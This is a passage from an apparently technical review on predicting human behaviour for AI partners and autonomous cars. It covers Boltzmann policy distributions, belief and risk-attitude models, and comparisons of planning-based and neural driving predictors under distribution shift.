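The exponential gives more weight to policies that earn more, but it does not make the modelled person consistent. In the commuter example, we built in consistency by allowing only habits that the commuter follows 90% of the time. Laidlaw and Dragan build it into a *base distribution*, which describes how common each policy would be if reward did not matter. The action probabilities in each state are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities, with a parameter α. When α is low, most policies nearly always take the same action in a given state, so one observation is very informative. Past actions are less useful for prediction when α is high, because policies mix their actions. In tests on recordings of people, α = 0.2 gave better predictions than α = 1, which supports the assumption that people are consistent.

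Observing a person's action in one state can also change the model's predictions for other states. Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate this with an agent that repeatedly walks around an obstacle to fetch apples. A policy that goes left at one square and right at the next never gets past the obstacle, so policies with high returns keep going the same way at neighbouring squares. Once the agent has gone around to the right, the model predicts that it will go right on later trips.

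### Computing with whole policies

An Overcooked policy needs six probabilities for every possible state of the kitchen, so a machine cannot list the policies and add them up. Laidlaw and Dragan instead train a neural network f(s, z) that takes a state s and a list z of random numbers, and returns the probability of each action. Each z defines one policy, because z stays fixed for a whole run. The list has 1,000 numbers for Overcooked and two for the apple-picking task. After training on the apple-picking task, one number controlled the agent's direction on the way to the tree and the other controlled its direction on the way back.

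Training should make the network's distribution over policies, q, match the Boltzmann policy distribution, p. Relative entropy measures the mismatch. Since log p(π) is βJ(π) plus a constant, if we measure probabilities relative to the base distribution, minimising KL(q ‖ p) is the same as maximising

E_q[βJ(π)] + H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of q. The network should therefore produce policies that earn a lot but also differ from one another. Reinforcement learning can increase the first term, but the entropy is too hard to calculate directly. Laidlaw and Dragan use the fact that it equals a constant minus KL(q ‖ base), and estimate that quantity with a second network, the *discriminator*.

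The discriminator looks at ten states and the action a policy took in each, and returns a score d. Its training minimises

E_q[log(1 + e^(−d))] + E_base[log(1 + e^d)]

which pushes scores up for policies from the first network and down for policies from the base distribution. For any single policy, setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives e^d = q(π)/base(π). The best score is therefore the logarithm of that ratio, and its average over policies from q is exactly KL(q ‖ base). The first network can then maximise E_q[βJ(π) − d(π)], which rewards policies for scoring well in the game and for being hard to distinguish from base policies. Laidlaw and Dragan found this training prone to instability, a common problem when two networks train against each other.

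To predict a person, the machine still has to work out which values of z fit their actions so far. One method approximates the belief about z by treating the numbers in z as independent, each with a bell-shaped distribution. The method is slow, and it cannot represent a belief divided between two quite different policies.

Laidlaw and Dragan avoided calculating the belief by training a sequence model instead (a transformer, the type of network behind most language models). They drew 50,000 policies from the network, played a game with each, and trained the model to predict each action from the current state and everything before it. To predict well, the model has to pick up a player's habits during the game. Since the simulated players all come from the Boltzmann policy distribution, it learns to approximate the predictions Bayes' rule would give. The method needs no human recordings if the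 designer knows the reward.

### How well it predicted people

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the models on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of pairs of people playing three Overcooked layouts, in games of about three minutes. At each step, a model predicted the person's next action from the game so far. The self-play agent and the Boltzmann-rational model did no better than random guessing on any layout. The Boltzmann policy distribution, with the sequence model, did almost as well as a behaviour-cloned model trained on separate recordings of people playing the same layout.

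However, players were standing still in most of the recorded time steps, so a model can score well by predicting that they will stand still. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore repeated the comparison without those steps. Boltzmann rationality improved, but the other two models were still better. The Boltzmann policy distribution was slightly less accurate than the clone at predicting the action people took.

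The same check shows that the reward matters. A version that ignored the reward and learned only from random policies seemed to predict about as well as the clone, but mostly because it predicted that players would stay put. It predicted poorly when the steps where players stayed put were excluded.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to Boltzmann rationality. Laidlaw and Dragan set β = 10 for both models because lower values produced policies that earned almost no reward, not because 10 fitted human behaviour. Setting β = 0 is equivalent to random guessing, so a β fitted to these recordings would have predicted them at least as well as chance. Even with a fitted β, the model could not have learned a player's habits.

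They also trained machine partners against each model of the person, then tested the partners with a human proxy, a simulated player cloned from other recordings, rather than with real people. Partners trained with the Boltzmann policy distribution consistently did better than those trained with Boltzmann rationality. They approached the score of partners trained with a clone, but did not always match it, notably in a layout where neither cook can make soup alone.

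Giving the partner a memory of the person's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising because the model's main advantage is learning habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that policies with memory are hard to train. The proxy may also be partly responsible, since it blends many people's habits and so leaves fewer personal ones for the partner to learn. If so, the improvement came mostly from practising with varied but competent partners.

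### False beliefs about how things work

A model of habits predicts that a person will keep making a mistake but does not explain why. Other models include a cause, which can help us predict when the mistake should stop.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, consider people who are wrong about what their actions do. Their model is soft value iteration with one change:

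Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], where s′ follows T_φ

The next state s′ comes from T_φ, the transition function the person *believes* is correct, instead of the real one. The parameters φ describe those beliefs, and the person makes Boltzmann choices based on the resulting values.

Suppose the commuter thinks the 11-minute route takes 9 minutes. At β = 1, the predicted probability of that route rises from 0.24 to 0.71. If a road sign then shows the true times, the prediction returns to 0.24. Our three-habit model would still predict 0.90, because the sign doesn't change the roads or the reward.

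To learn φ, the machine watches the person do tasks with known rewards and finds the beliefs that make their actions most likely. But very different beliefs can fit the actions equally well. With only one task, for example, the machine might infer that the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues reduce this problem by using several tasks with different goals. They also tried allowing only beliefs in which each action has the effect of some real action, as when someone confuses left and right.

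In a simulated grid, standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong reward for an agent with false beliefs. It inferred an accurate reward once it used the fitted beliefs. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did much worse, as we would expect from the proof that behaviour alone cannot separate them.

Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. There were nine tasks, each with the flags in a different place. Players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The fitted beliefs described a slower game than the real one, and explained the players' actions better than the real physics did.

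An assistant then used these beliefs to translate the player's commands. For each command, it worked out where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action whose real effect was closest. With this help, people landed significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

This shows that the fitted beliefs were useful, but not that players held them. Someone with slow reactions might also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues mention that people might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help any player. Comparing it with an assistant that only slowed the craft down would have helped test this.

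### Attitudes to risk

People also make consistent choices about risk that do not maximise their average reward. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, model these with *cumulative prospect theory*, a theory from behavioural economics in which people distort both rewards and probabilities:

v(R) = R^m for gains, and −λ(−R)^n for losses

w(p) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)^(1/k)

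If m and n are below 1, each extra point matters less as the amount grows. If λ is above 1, losses count for more than equal gains. If k is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. The value of k can differ between gains and losses. The model uses the distorted values and probabilities to calculate a new average for each option, then applies the Boltzmann formula.

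In one experiment, a person and a robot arm stack cups into a tower. A stable tower always earns 20 points. An unstable tower earns 105 if it stays up but collapses 80% of the time, so it earns 21 on average. Because 21 is more than 20, Boltzmann rationality gives the stable tower at most a 0.5 probability of being chosen, whatever the value of β. In an online survey of 50 people, 84% chose the stable tower.

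With m = 0.5 and undistorted probabilities, the stable tower has a value of √20 = 4.5 and the unstable one 0.2 × √105 = 2.0. At β = 1, the predicted probability of choosing the stable tower is 0.92. With m = 0.9 and k = 0.6, however, a 20% chance feels like 26%, and the model favours the unstable tower, which now has a value of 17 against 15 for the stable one. Since the theory can fit either choice, choosing between these predictions requires data on the people in question.

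Kwon and colleagues also asked 30 people whether they would stop or accelerate at a yellow light. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, while stopping meant a fine for returning a rental car late. Most people chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and accelerating was better on average. The prospect-theory model fitted these answers much better than Boltzmann rationality. When the light was 95% likely to turn red, stopping was the better choice and the two models fitted equally well. In other questions, where one option was clearly better on average, people chose it 93% of the time, so a model of risk matters mainly when the options are close.

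In both surveys, the researchers measured each model's fit on the same answers they had used to fit it. With two options, the answers to each question reduce to one percentage, and the prospect-theory model has six adjustable numbers, so it was almost certain to fit well. A 2021 version of *When Humans Aren't Optimal* reports a better test, in which Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to each of 17 people's choices in one maze and then predicted the same people's choices in another. The prospect-theory model predicted those choices significantly better overall.

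In the second maze, 12 people gave up a guaranteed 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth only 1.25 on average. Yet 15 avoided a path with a 5% chance of a large loss, although that path was worth slightly more on average than the one they took. At least 10 people must have done both. Giving too much weight to small probabilities would explain both choices, whereas a general taste for caution would explain only the second.

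The researchers also tested whether better predictions help a robot. Ten people built a tower once with each version of the robot arm, after ten practice rounds. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials, so the version that assumed Boltzmann rationality often reached for a cup the person wanted. With the version that accounted for risk, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. However, the robot only had to predict one choice between two towers. A robot that expected people to choose as most of the online participants had would have made the same prediction.

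### Limited planning

A person may know the rules and the odds but not think far enough ahead. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives an example of someone in a maze with two prizes. The person goes to the better prize when it is easy to find, but to the other one when finding the better prize takes more searching. The best path is equally long in both cases. Boltzmann rationality therefore predicts the same behaviour in both, because an action's probability depends on its true value and not on how much work it takes to discover that value.

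Jacob and colleagues model the work directly. If b is the number of planning steps a person takes before acting, the probability of an action is

π(a | s) = Σ_b P(b | η) × π_b(a | s)

where π_b is the policy of someone who stops planning after b steps, and η describes how often this person, or a group of similar people, plans for each length of time. The model learns η and the reward together. This might seem to require a separate planning run for every b. But a planner that searches 20 moves ahead has already searched 1, 2 and 3 moves ahead on the way, so a single run covers every shorter one.

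The method was tested in three settings. In the mazes, the agents were simulated and planned the way the new model assumes, with searches of between 1 and 20 moves. The new model predicted 44% of their actions, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. This confirms that the method can recover planning limits where they exist.

The results with people were much closer. Jacob and colleagues used nearly 47,000 recorded rounds of a game in which one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out. Here, each planning step represents a step of reasoning about how the listener will interpret a word. When they fitted the models separately to players of different skill, the new model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann version 83.9%. When they grouped the rounds by difficulty instead, the Boltzmann version did slightly better.

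In chess, the new model predicted 44.2% of people's moves. A pure imitation model predicted 42.1%, and a search model that instead adjusted how far players rely on habit predicted 43.8%. Both search models used the imitation model to guide their search. Jacob and colleagues had trained the imitation model on about six million moves, so the chess result provides little evidence about how well the approach works with sparse data.

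The estimates of planning time are more persuasive than the accuracy figures because the estimates rose with a chess player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move, even though the model had no information about what these labels meant. A machine could use such estimates to decide when a person needs a hint.

### Rationality that varies by state

People also find some situations harder than others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the single β with a function of the state:

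p(τ) ∝ exp(Σ_s β(s) × r(s))

where the sum runs over the states in the trajectory τ, and β(s), like the reward r(s), is a weighted sum of features. As with a single β, recordings of one person determine only the product of β(s) and r(s). Lerner therefore proposes using several people who share a reward but differ in where they are reliable. In a small simulated grid, the method recovered the parameters that had generated the behaviour. Lerner planned further experiments but did not run them.

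A low β(s) at a confusing junction should make the commuter choose more randomly there. In this formula, it instead reduces the importance of the reward received at the junction, as if the commuter cared less about time spent waiting there. We could apply β(s) to the choice itself, with π(a | s) ∝ exp(β(s) × Q(s, a)), to make decisions at the junction noisier.

Researchers who train language models from people's comparisons have explored similar ideas. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes versions in which β depends on the question and on the person answering, and a simpler one in which people follow the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and otherwise answer at random. Horter and colleagues lower β for choices that look biased.

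All of these can reduce the influence of unreliable choices, but a β that scales the choice cannot represent a mistake that someone makes most of the time, because the best option is always at least as likely as any other unless β is negative. If a commuter takes the 11-minute route nine days out of ten, lowering β can raise the predicted probability of that route to at most one in three.

### The cost of a more flexible model

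Each added bias lets a model fit more kinds of behaviour, so the model rules out fewer. With the true journey times and a single β, our model of the commuter can never make the 11-minute route the most likely choice. If we let the commuter hold any belief about the times of two of the routes, the model can match any choice frequencies in which every route has a nonzero probability. It then makes no specific prediction until we have watched the commuter for a while, so it loses its advantage over an imitation-based model. Laidlaw and Dragan similarly argue that inverse reinforcement learning with a very flexible reward function becomes equivalent to imitation.

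Kwon and colleagues warn that their extra parameters could cause overfitting when data are scarce. Reddy and colleagues used at most seven numbers to describe beliefs in their continuous tasks, and expect that using more would require better ways to choose between explanations that fit equally well.

Extra parameters are worth having if they carry over from one situation to another. If the commuter thinks the river route takes nine minutes, that belief should also affect what they do when another road closes. A single choice between two towers doesn't test whether parameters carry over, but the nine landing sites and the second maze do, because one set of beliefs or attitudes had to account for several situations.

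A designer also has to pick the right bias, but the commuter's four trips fit three explanations equally well. The commuter may hold a false belief, fear occasional jams on the 10-minute route, or have stopped searching too early.

The Boltzmann policy distribution avoids this choice and adapts within minutes, but it predicts that a habit will continue after its cause has gone. We do not yet know which approach predicts people better, because none of these studies compares the named biases with the Boltzmann policy distribution on the same people. Lerner's unfinished experiments included this comparison, using recordings of 88 Overcooked players.

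## Driving: tests against imitation-based models

Any model that assumes a goal will get some of a person's habits wrong. To choose between a goal-based model and an imitation-based one, we need to know how much those errors hurt performance, and how much worse the imitation-based model performs in situations its recordings don't cover. Swamy and colleagues tested both in a driving simulation, where they could control exactly how wrong the assumptions were. Sun and colleagues then compared the two kinds of model on recordings of real drivers. The neural networks in both studies are old, but researchers have since tested much larger ones under similar conditions.

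### A merge that depends on the other driver

In the 2020 version of Swamy and colleagues' study, a robot car drives in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with a human driver behind it in the middle or left lane. Two trucks block the middle and right lanes further ahead, so the robot has to move left. It can wait for the driver to pass and merge behind, or merge in front and rely on the driver to slow down. Merging in front earns more reward because the robot loses less forward progress, but a planner will choose it only if its model predicts that the driver will make room.

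The "human" was a program that chose the best plan for the next five time steps. It had access to the robot's plan, and the researchers had tuned its reward weights until the driving looked natural. In the first experiment, the theory-of-mind model's assumptions about this driver were exactly right, and it only had to learn the weights.

All the models of the driver started from recordings of the driver alone on the road, which taught them to predict lane keeping and normal speeds. After that, they differed in where their data came from:

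- The theory-of-mind model learned from recordings of the driver near a robot that moved at constant speed.
- The *off-policy* black box, a neural network, learned from the same kind of recordings.
- The *on-policy* black box alternated between driving with its current model and retraining on the results, much like DAgger.
- The *idealised* black box also learned from recordings of the driver responding to a robot that already followed the best policy.

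A real robot could not collect the idealised recordings, because finding the best policy requires knowing how the driver will respond. Swamy and colleagues included these recordings because recordings of people merging in front of each other might serve the same purpose. The team also trained a model-free learner.

The theory-of-mind model earned the most reward and needed the least data. The robot using it merged in front of the driver from the start, before the model had any data on how the driver reacted to another car. At that stage the theory-of-mind model and the black boxes made very similar predictions, but the planner also uses how much the driver's predicted plan changes when the robot's plan changes slightly. For the neural network this change was close to zero, because the driver had no other car to react to in the solo recordings. The theory-of-mind model includes a term for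 closeness to other cars, so its predicted driver slows down as the robot moves in.

This head start was partly luck. Recordings without a second car contain no information about how strongly the driver avoids one, so the weight on closeness presumably stayed near its starting value. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the theory-of-mind model would have looked the same as the unsuccessful black boxes if it had had a different starting point and the later recordings had also contained no reactions.

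The off-policy black box never learned to merge in front. A car at constant speed has only a mild effect on the driver, and the network could not extrapolate from that to the strong effect of a merge. A theory-of-mind model can make that extrapolation more easily because it applies the same closeness weight at every distance.

The on-policy black box also failed, which is more surprising because collecting new data is the usual remedy for distribution shift. Its first model predicted that the driver would not make room, so the robot waited, and the new recordings showed only how the driver behaves near a waiting robot. Retraining on them could make the model very accurate for that situation without correcting its prediction about merging. To learn that merging works, the robot would have had to try it despite that prediction.

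The idealised black box eventually earned about as much reward as the theory-of-mind model, but needed about ten times as much data. Swamy and colleagues note that even then its robot, on average, waited for the driver to pass, so it may not have fully learned the manoeuvre. The ranking was the same when they removed the limits on how sharply the cars could steer and accelerate.

The model-free learner probably did worst because it had to learn how cars move as well as how the driver reacts, and because it explored by adding random noise to its steering and acceleration, which makes a precise merge hard to complete.

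### Drivers who break the assumptions

Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated driver to violate the theory-of-mind model's assumptions, and retrained the models on the changed driver. An earlier version of the study, from January 2019, tested most of the same drivers on a different task. The table shows which model earned more reward in that version once both had plenty of data.

| Driver | How it breaks the assumptions | Higher reward in the 2019 version |
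|---|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Cannot see cars in its blind spots | Theory of mind |
| Lane prediction | Swerves out of a lane if the robot angles slightly towards it | Theory of mind |
| Myopic | Plans one step ahead instead of five | Black box, after about 500 samples |
| Uneven distance | Minds closeness more in some directions than in others | Black box, after about 900 samples |
| Weak controls | Can only accelerate and turn half as hard | Theory of mind |
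| Blind-spot protective | Dislikes having a car in its blind spot | Theory of mind |
| Panicking | Has weak controls, and stops if a car is less than two lengths behind | Black box, by a wide margin |
| Aggressive | Wants to be just in front of the robot | Not tested |

In the 2019 task, the robot started behind the driver and got ten times as much reward for progress as the driver. Its best plan was to move slightly off-centre so that the driver would move over. Only two black-box models were tested. The one that retrained on its own interactions almost matched the theory-of-mind model with the original driver, but used about 100 times as much data. Swamy and colleagues concluded at the time that a black-box model eventually outperforms the theory-of-mind model if the driver departs far enough from the latter's assumptions.

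They later found that a robot with a bad model still chooses the right plan in this task, because when a robot approaches from behind, most wrong predictions have the driver moving out of its lane. They designed the 2020 merge so that predicting the robot's influence would matter more. Some of the modified drivers in 2019 had also hardly tested the assumptions. For instance, a driver with blind spots behaved much like the original one, because a car coming from directly behind is almost never in a blind spot.

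In the 2020 version, the theory-of-mind model was again ahead at first with every modified driver. The black box, which had idealised data where possible, caught up in most cases but did not overtake it. Swamy and colleagues found that the theory-of-mind model's predictions were still imperfect, and that its advantage came from how those predictions affected the planner. The results therefore don't show that its wrong assumptions were harmless when data was plentiful.

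### How a wrong prediction can lead to a better plan

The robot's planner looked only a few steps ahead and searched only for plans close to its current one. The theory-of-mind model predicted that the aggressive driver would slow more than it did, so the planner chose to merge in front. The merge was worse than predicted over those few steps, but it left the robot better off over the whole run.

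Suppose merging in front is worth 2 points of progress within the planner's horizon and 6 over the whole run. Getting close to the driver costs 1 point if the driver slows and 3 if they do not, and waiting earns 0. If the driver does not slow, the results are:

| Prediction | Planner's estimate for merging | Decision | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver slows (wrong) | 2 − 1 = 1 | Merge | 6 − 3 = 3 |
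| Driver does not slow (right) | 2 − 3 = −1 | Wait | 0 |

A planner that looked far enough ahead would merge whichever prediction it used. In this test, the model is too optimistic about the driver and the planner gives too little weight to later progress, so the two errors cancel. If merging led to trouble later, the same optimism would make the outcome worse. Swamy and colleagues warn that theory-of-mind models might combine particularly badly with short-horizon planners in other environments.

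The result also depends on the reward function the researchers chose. It gave a high score to cutting in front of an aggressive driver who barely slows down, but a designer who put more weight on safety might prefer the robot that waited.

Despite their 2020 results, Swamy and colleagues expect black-box models to outperform theory-of-mind models on average if they have enough data from the right situations. The bias-variance trade-off would predict this, and their main evidence is that it happened for three drivers in the 2019 version. Getting data from the right situations may be harder than getting enough of it, as the results for the on-policy black-box model showed.

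### Meeting a new driver without retraining

A robot will often meet people who differ from those in its recordings. In 2019, Swamy and colleagues therefore tested the models they had trained on the original driver with the modified drivers. The theory-of-mind model did better with all seven, including those for whom a retrained black-box model would have outperformed it. The assumptions that limited its performance when data was plentiful made it more reliable with drivers it hadn't been trained on.

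The 2020 results were similar but less uniform. The theory-of-mind model did better than the black-box model with the aggressive driver and the one with an obstructed view. Both models did about as well as before with the lane-prediction and blind-spot-protective drivers, who behaved much like the original. The myopic, panicking and weak-control drivers all moved more slowly, which made it easier to merge in front of them. The theory-of-mind robot kept merging and earned more reward than it had with the original driver, while the black-box model made poor predictions in these unfamiliar situations.

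These comparisons probably favour the theory-of-mind model, because the researchers made every driver by modifying a program that fits the model's assumptions. Most of the modified drivers still maximise a reward with nearly the same features. A real driver singing along to the radio might depart from the model in ways that none of these programs do.

### Real drivers in unfamiliar conditions

Sun and colleagues used recordings of real traffic, including roundabouts and intersections. Their imitation-based predictor was a recurrent neural network that processed each car's recent positions in order and combined information about nearby cars. Their planning-based predictor started with the most distant cars and worked inwards. One of its features was progress towards a short-term goal, such as a stop sign ahead.

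They tested both predictors on new recordings from familiar conditions and then under three kinds of distribution shift:

- **New exits.** They trained on 1,948 examples of cars that left a roundabout by one exit, then tested on all its exits.
- **New maps.** They trained on 39,764 examples from all exits of the same roundabout, then tested on other roads.
- **Added noise.** They trained on all the maps, then added random errors to the cars' recorded positions at test time.

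The table gives the average distance, in metres, between the predicted and actual positions.

| Shift | Neural, familiar | Neural, shifted | Planning, familiar | Planning, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New exits | 0.53 | 2.96 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| New maps | 0.37 | 1.69 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Added noise | 0.36 | 7.09 | 0.82 | 1.04 |

In familiar conditions, the neural predictor's error was 27% to 57% lower than the planning-based predictor's. When conditions shifted, its error grew about 5- to 20-fold, while the planning-based predictor's grew by less than a third.

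When conditions differed from those in training, the neural predictor's errors were often obvious. It predicted sharp turns towards the exit it had seen in training, or paths that went through obstacles and off the road. Even in familiar conditions, it sometimes predicted that a car waiting at a stop sign or in a queue would move forward, because stationary cars were fairly rare in the recordings it was trained on. The planning-based predictor handled these cases easily, but it sometimes produced unnatural movements when its features left out something the driver cared about or its search stopped at a poor solution.

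The planning-based predictor was stable partly because it was given the car's general path, including the exit. Both predictors received this path, and the planning-based one always followed it, so it could turn towards the wrong exit only when the path itself was wrong, as it was in some recordings. On the road, a machine would usually have to infer the exit. The experiment shows that planning copes well with new surroundings when the destination is known, an easier task than predicting a stranger's whole route.

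The noise test is a better check on this point, because the two predictors had the same path and only their data on the car's past changed. The planning-based predictor got some cars' speeds and directions wrong, and so predicted, for example, that a car would go much slower than it did. But its errors were moderate because it still predicted sensible courses for the cars.

### Knowing when to switch

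Since each predictor did better in different conditions, Sun and colleagues tried using the neural predictor by default and switching to the planning-based one when the neural prediction was likely to be bad. It is hard to recognise those cases without knowing what the driver will do, so they compared four methods for doing it.

**Disagreement.** Sun and colleagues trained five copies of the neural predictor from different random starting weights and switched when the copies predicted very different final positions. This missed many errors because the copies often made the same wrong prediction. If every car in the recordings leaves by the east exit, all five copies can learn to predict an eastward turn and still predict it when a car goes north. They suspect that the usual training procedure leads networks to similar solutions even when the data would allow others. The results were also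 very sensitive to how they measured disagreement.

**Unfamiliar inputs.** They trained a second network to distinguish real recordings from artificial ones and switched when it classified a new input as artificial. This worked better than switching based on disagreement, but the network received only the cars' past movements and no information about the road, so it could miss an unfamiliar exit if the approaching car had moved normally until then.

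**Suspicious predictions.** They labelled a training prediction as bad if its error was more than two standard deviations above the average, then trained a classifier to recognise bad predictions. The classifier received the predicted path as well as the input, so it could detect signs such as a car leaving the road or ignoring a stop sign. It trained only on familiar conditions, but the same signs also appeared under distribution shift. It would miss a wrong prediction that looked plausible.

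They compared the prediction with the driver's actual movements, and switched if those movements were unlikely under the prediction. This is the same idea as in Fisac and colleagues' drone, which lowered its confidence in its model when a walker behaved unexpectedly.

The next table gives the average errors under shift, again in metres.

| Predictor | New exits | New maps | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
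| Neural only | 2.96 | 1.69 | 7.09 |
| Planning only | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Switch on disagreement | 1.27 | 0.94 | 2.27 |
| Switch on unfamiliar inputs | 0.91 | Not reported | 1.46 |
| Switch on suspicious predictions | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| Switch after watching for 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.52 |
| Switch after watching for 30 steps | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The classifier did better than either predictor alone in the first two tests and about as well as planning in the third. It was also nearly as accurate as the neural predictor in familiar conditions, where its errors were 0.54, 0.37 and 0.35 metres.

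Watching for 30 steps identified every bad prediction, but the predictions only covered 30 steps, so the machine had already observed everything it was supposed to forecast. These figures are therefore an upper limit on what perfect switching could achieve. After five steps, the method correctly judged only 52% to 75% of predictions in familiar conditions, and 85% to 95% under shift. Sun and colleagues recommend the method as a fallback alongside a faster one.

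Counting correct judgements can be misleading. Judgements based on disagreement were correct about 82% of the time in the noise test, yet the resulting error was more than twice that of planning alone. A few missed predictions that are wrong by many metres can outweigh many correct decisions.

A 2025 survey, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, still describes pairing a learned model with a rule-based one as a typical way to handle unfamiliar conditions. It says rules tend to give safer predictions but are less accurate over long horizons and capture less of the interaction between road users. Researchers also continue to look for better ways to detect distribution shift. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) tests a detector based on a predictor's gradients. The tests cover changes in city, weather and time of day, as well as manoeuvres deliberately left out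 of the training data.

### Larger predictors under shift

Sun and colleagues deliberately used basic predictors, and nearly 2,000 examples from one exit is very little data by current standards. They expected better architectures and more data to improve neural predictors, but thought problems with distribution shift and rare events would probably remain. Tests from 2025 and 2026 support both expectations.

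In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) trained three transformer models to predict paths on four large driving datasets and tested them on a fifth. Each model predicts six possible paths, and its score is the average error of the path closest to the real one.

| Predictor | Familiar datasets | New dataset | Selected interactive scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.57 m | 0.87 m |
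| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.64 m | 0.94 m |
| Autobot | 0.60 m | 0.69 m | 1.07 m |

On the new dataset, errors rose by 7% to 15%, far less than in Sun and colleagues' tests. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the training data, since earlier studies had found much larger drops. But in 50 scenes where a road user and the car would reach the same point at nearly the same time, errors were 57% to 78% higher than on the familiar datasets. The models therefore lost most accuracy where a good prediction mattered most for avoiding a collision. (These figures score the best of six guesses, so we cannot compare their absolute size with Sun and colleagues' errors.)

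Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, created shifts within a single dataset by holding back unusual scenes for testing. They trained and tested four transformer predictors and a simple neural predictor that uses only the target car's movement, on a total of about 45,000 driving scenes. The table shows how much the final-position error grew from familiar to held-back scenes.

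| Held-back scenes | Four transformer predictors | Simple predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | −1% to +1% | +1% |
| Crowded scenes, with the irrelevant road users removed | +21% to +27% | +12% |
| Scenes with more safety hazards | +8% to +21% | +3% |
| Unusual road layouts | +8% to +37% | −5% |

The crowded scenes test whether irrelevant road users change a prediction. Human annotators had marked which road users affected the car, and the researchers deleted the others. The prediction should ideally stay the same, but the transformers apparently depended on the deleted road users. In the road-layout test, the held-back roads were mostly long and straight. The simple predictor had slightly smaller errors on them, so the transformers' larger errors probably came from unfamiliarity rather than difficulty.

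In the hazardous scenes, final-position errors grew relatively little, but the share of scenes in which a predicted path came too close to another road user grew by 21% to 45%. Measuring average distance from the true path can therefore miss the most important kind of failure.

Although the simple predictor lost the least accuracy under shift, it was still the less accurate option, with a final-position error of 7.7 to 12.8 metres in the held-back scenes, compared with 2.4 to 5.5 metres for the transformers. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that the more stable predictor became the more accurate one. However, the simple predictor is not planning-based, and it ignores the road and other cars, which a reward function can take into account. Navarro and colleagues did not test a predictor that assumes goals, so we cannot tell from their results whether one would become more accurate than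 the transformers.

### A current predictor that learns rewards

Planning-based predictors have improved as well. *GoIRL* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, but replaces the short list of features with a neural network that assigns a reward to each square of a 25 × 25 grid around the car. Soft value iteration turns these rewards into a policy, and the model samples 600 paths from it. Another network turns the paths into smooth trajectories, which the model groups into a few main possibilities and then refines.

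On Argoverse, a standard benchmark, the best of six predictions from Pei and colleagues' planning-based predictor had a final-position error of 1.17 metres, compared with 1.19 to 1.45 for the four imitation-based models they chose for comparison. The predictor also had the lowest errors among the models they list on another benchmark, nuScenes. A planning-based predictor therefore need not be much less accurate than imitation-based models in familiar conditions, though Sun and colleagues' was. Much of this accuracy may come from the neural networks around the planner, so the results do not show that drivers behave as the reward model assumes.

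To test generalisation, Pei and colleagues marked part of the road as closed in some existing scenes. Their model changed its predictions to avoid the closed area, while an imitation-based model that also received information about drivable areas did not. A planner should handle this kind of change well, because the rewards for the squares that remain open are still meaningful. But they show only individual examples and one competing model, and do not report average errors for closed roads. We also cannot tell whether the imitation-based model would have avoided the closed area if its training data had included more closures.

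Waymo, the autonomous driving company, has much more data. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving, including construction zones, road closures and encounters with emergency vehicles. It found that a transformer's prediction loss fell as a power law with the computing power used for training. This much training data covers many situations that would be new to a model trained on less.

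Yet driving models also seem to need an unusually large amount of data. For the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which leaves more of the budget for training examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving models may need more data to learn less common ways of driving. A designer with a fleet of cars can collect that much data, but someone building a robot for a single kitchen probably cannot.

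### Better predictions and better driving

Swamy and colleagues had shown that more accurate predictions might not help a car drive, and Sun and colleagues did not test whether theirs would. Bouzidi and colleagues tested this with current predictors by connecting each one to two planners and simulating the 50 interactive scenes. One planner used only the most likely prediction for each road user. The other made a separate plan for each of several possible futures, but kept the first few steps the same so that it could delay choosing between them.

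The driving scores in the table combine safety, progress and comfort on a scale from 0 to 1. MTR-Mini is a version of MTR with 86% fewer parameters.

| Source of predictions | Planner using one future | Planner preparing for several |
|---|---|---|
| True future movements | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| MTR | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Wayformer | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Autobot | 0.585 | 0.790 |
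| Extrapolating current motion | 0.697 | 0.748 |

Wayformer was the most accurate predictor, but MTR-Mini led to better driving with both planners. With the planner that used only one predicted future, extrapolating each road user's current motion worked as well as any of the neural predictors. The neural predictions helped consistently only when the planner could use more than one predicted future.

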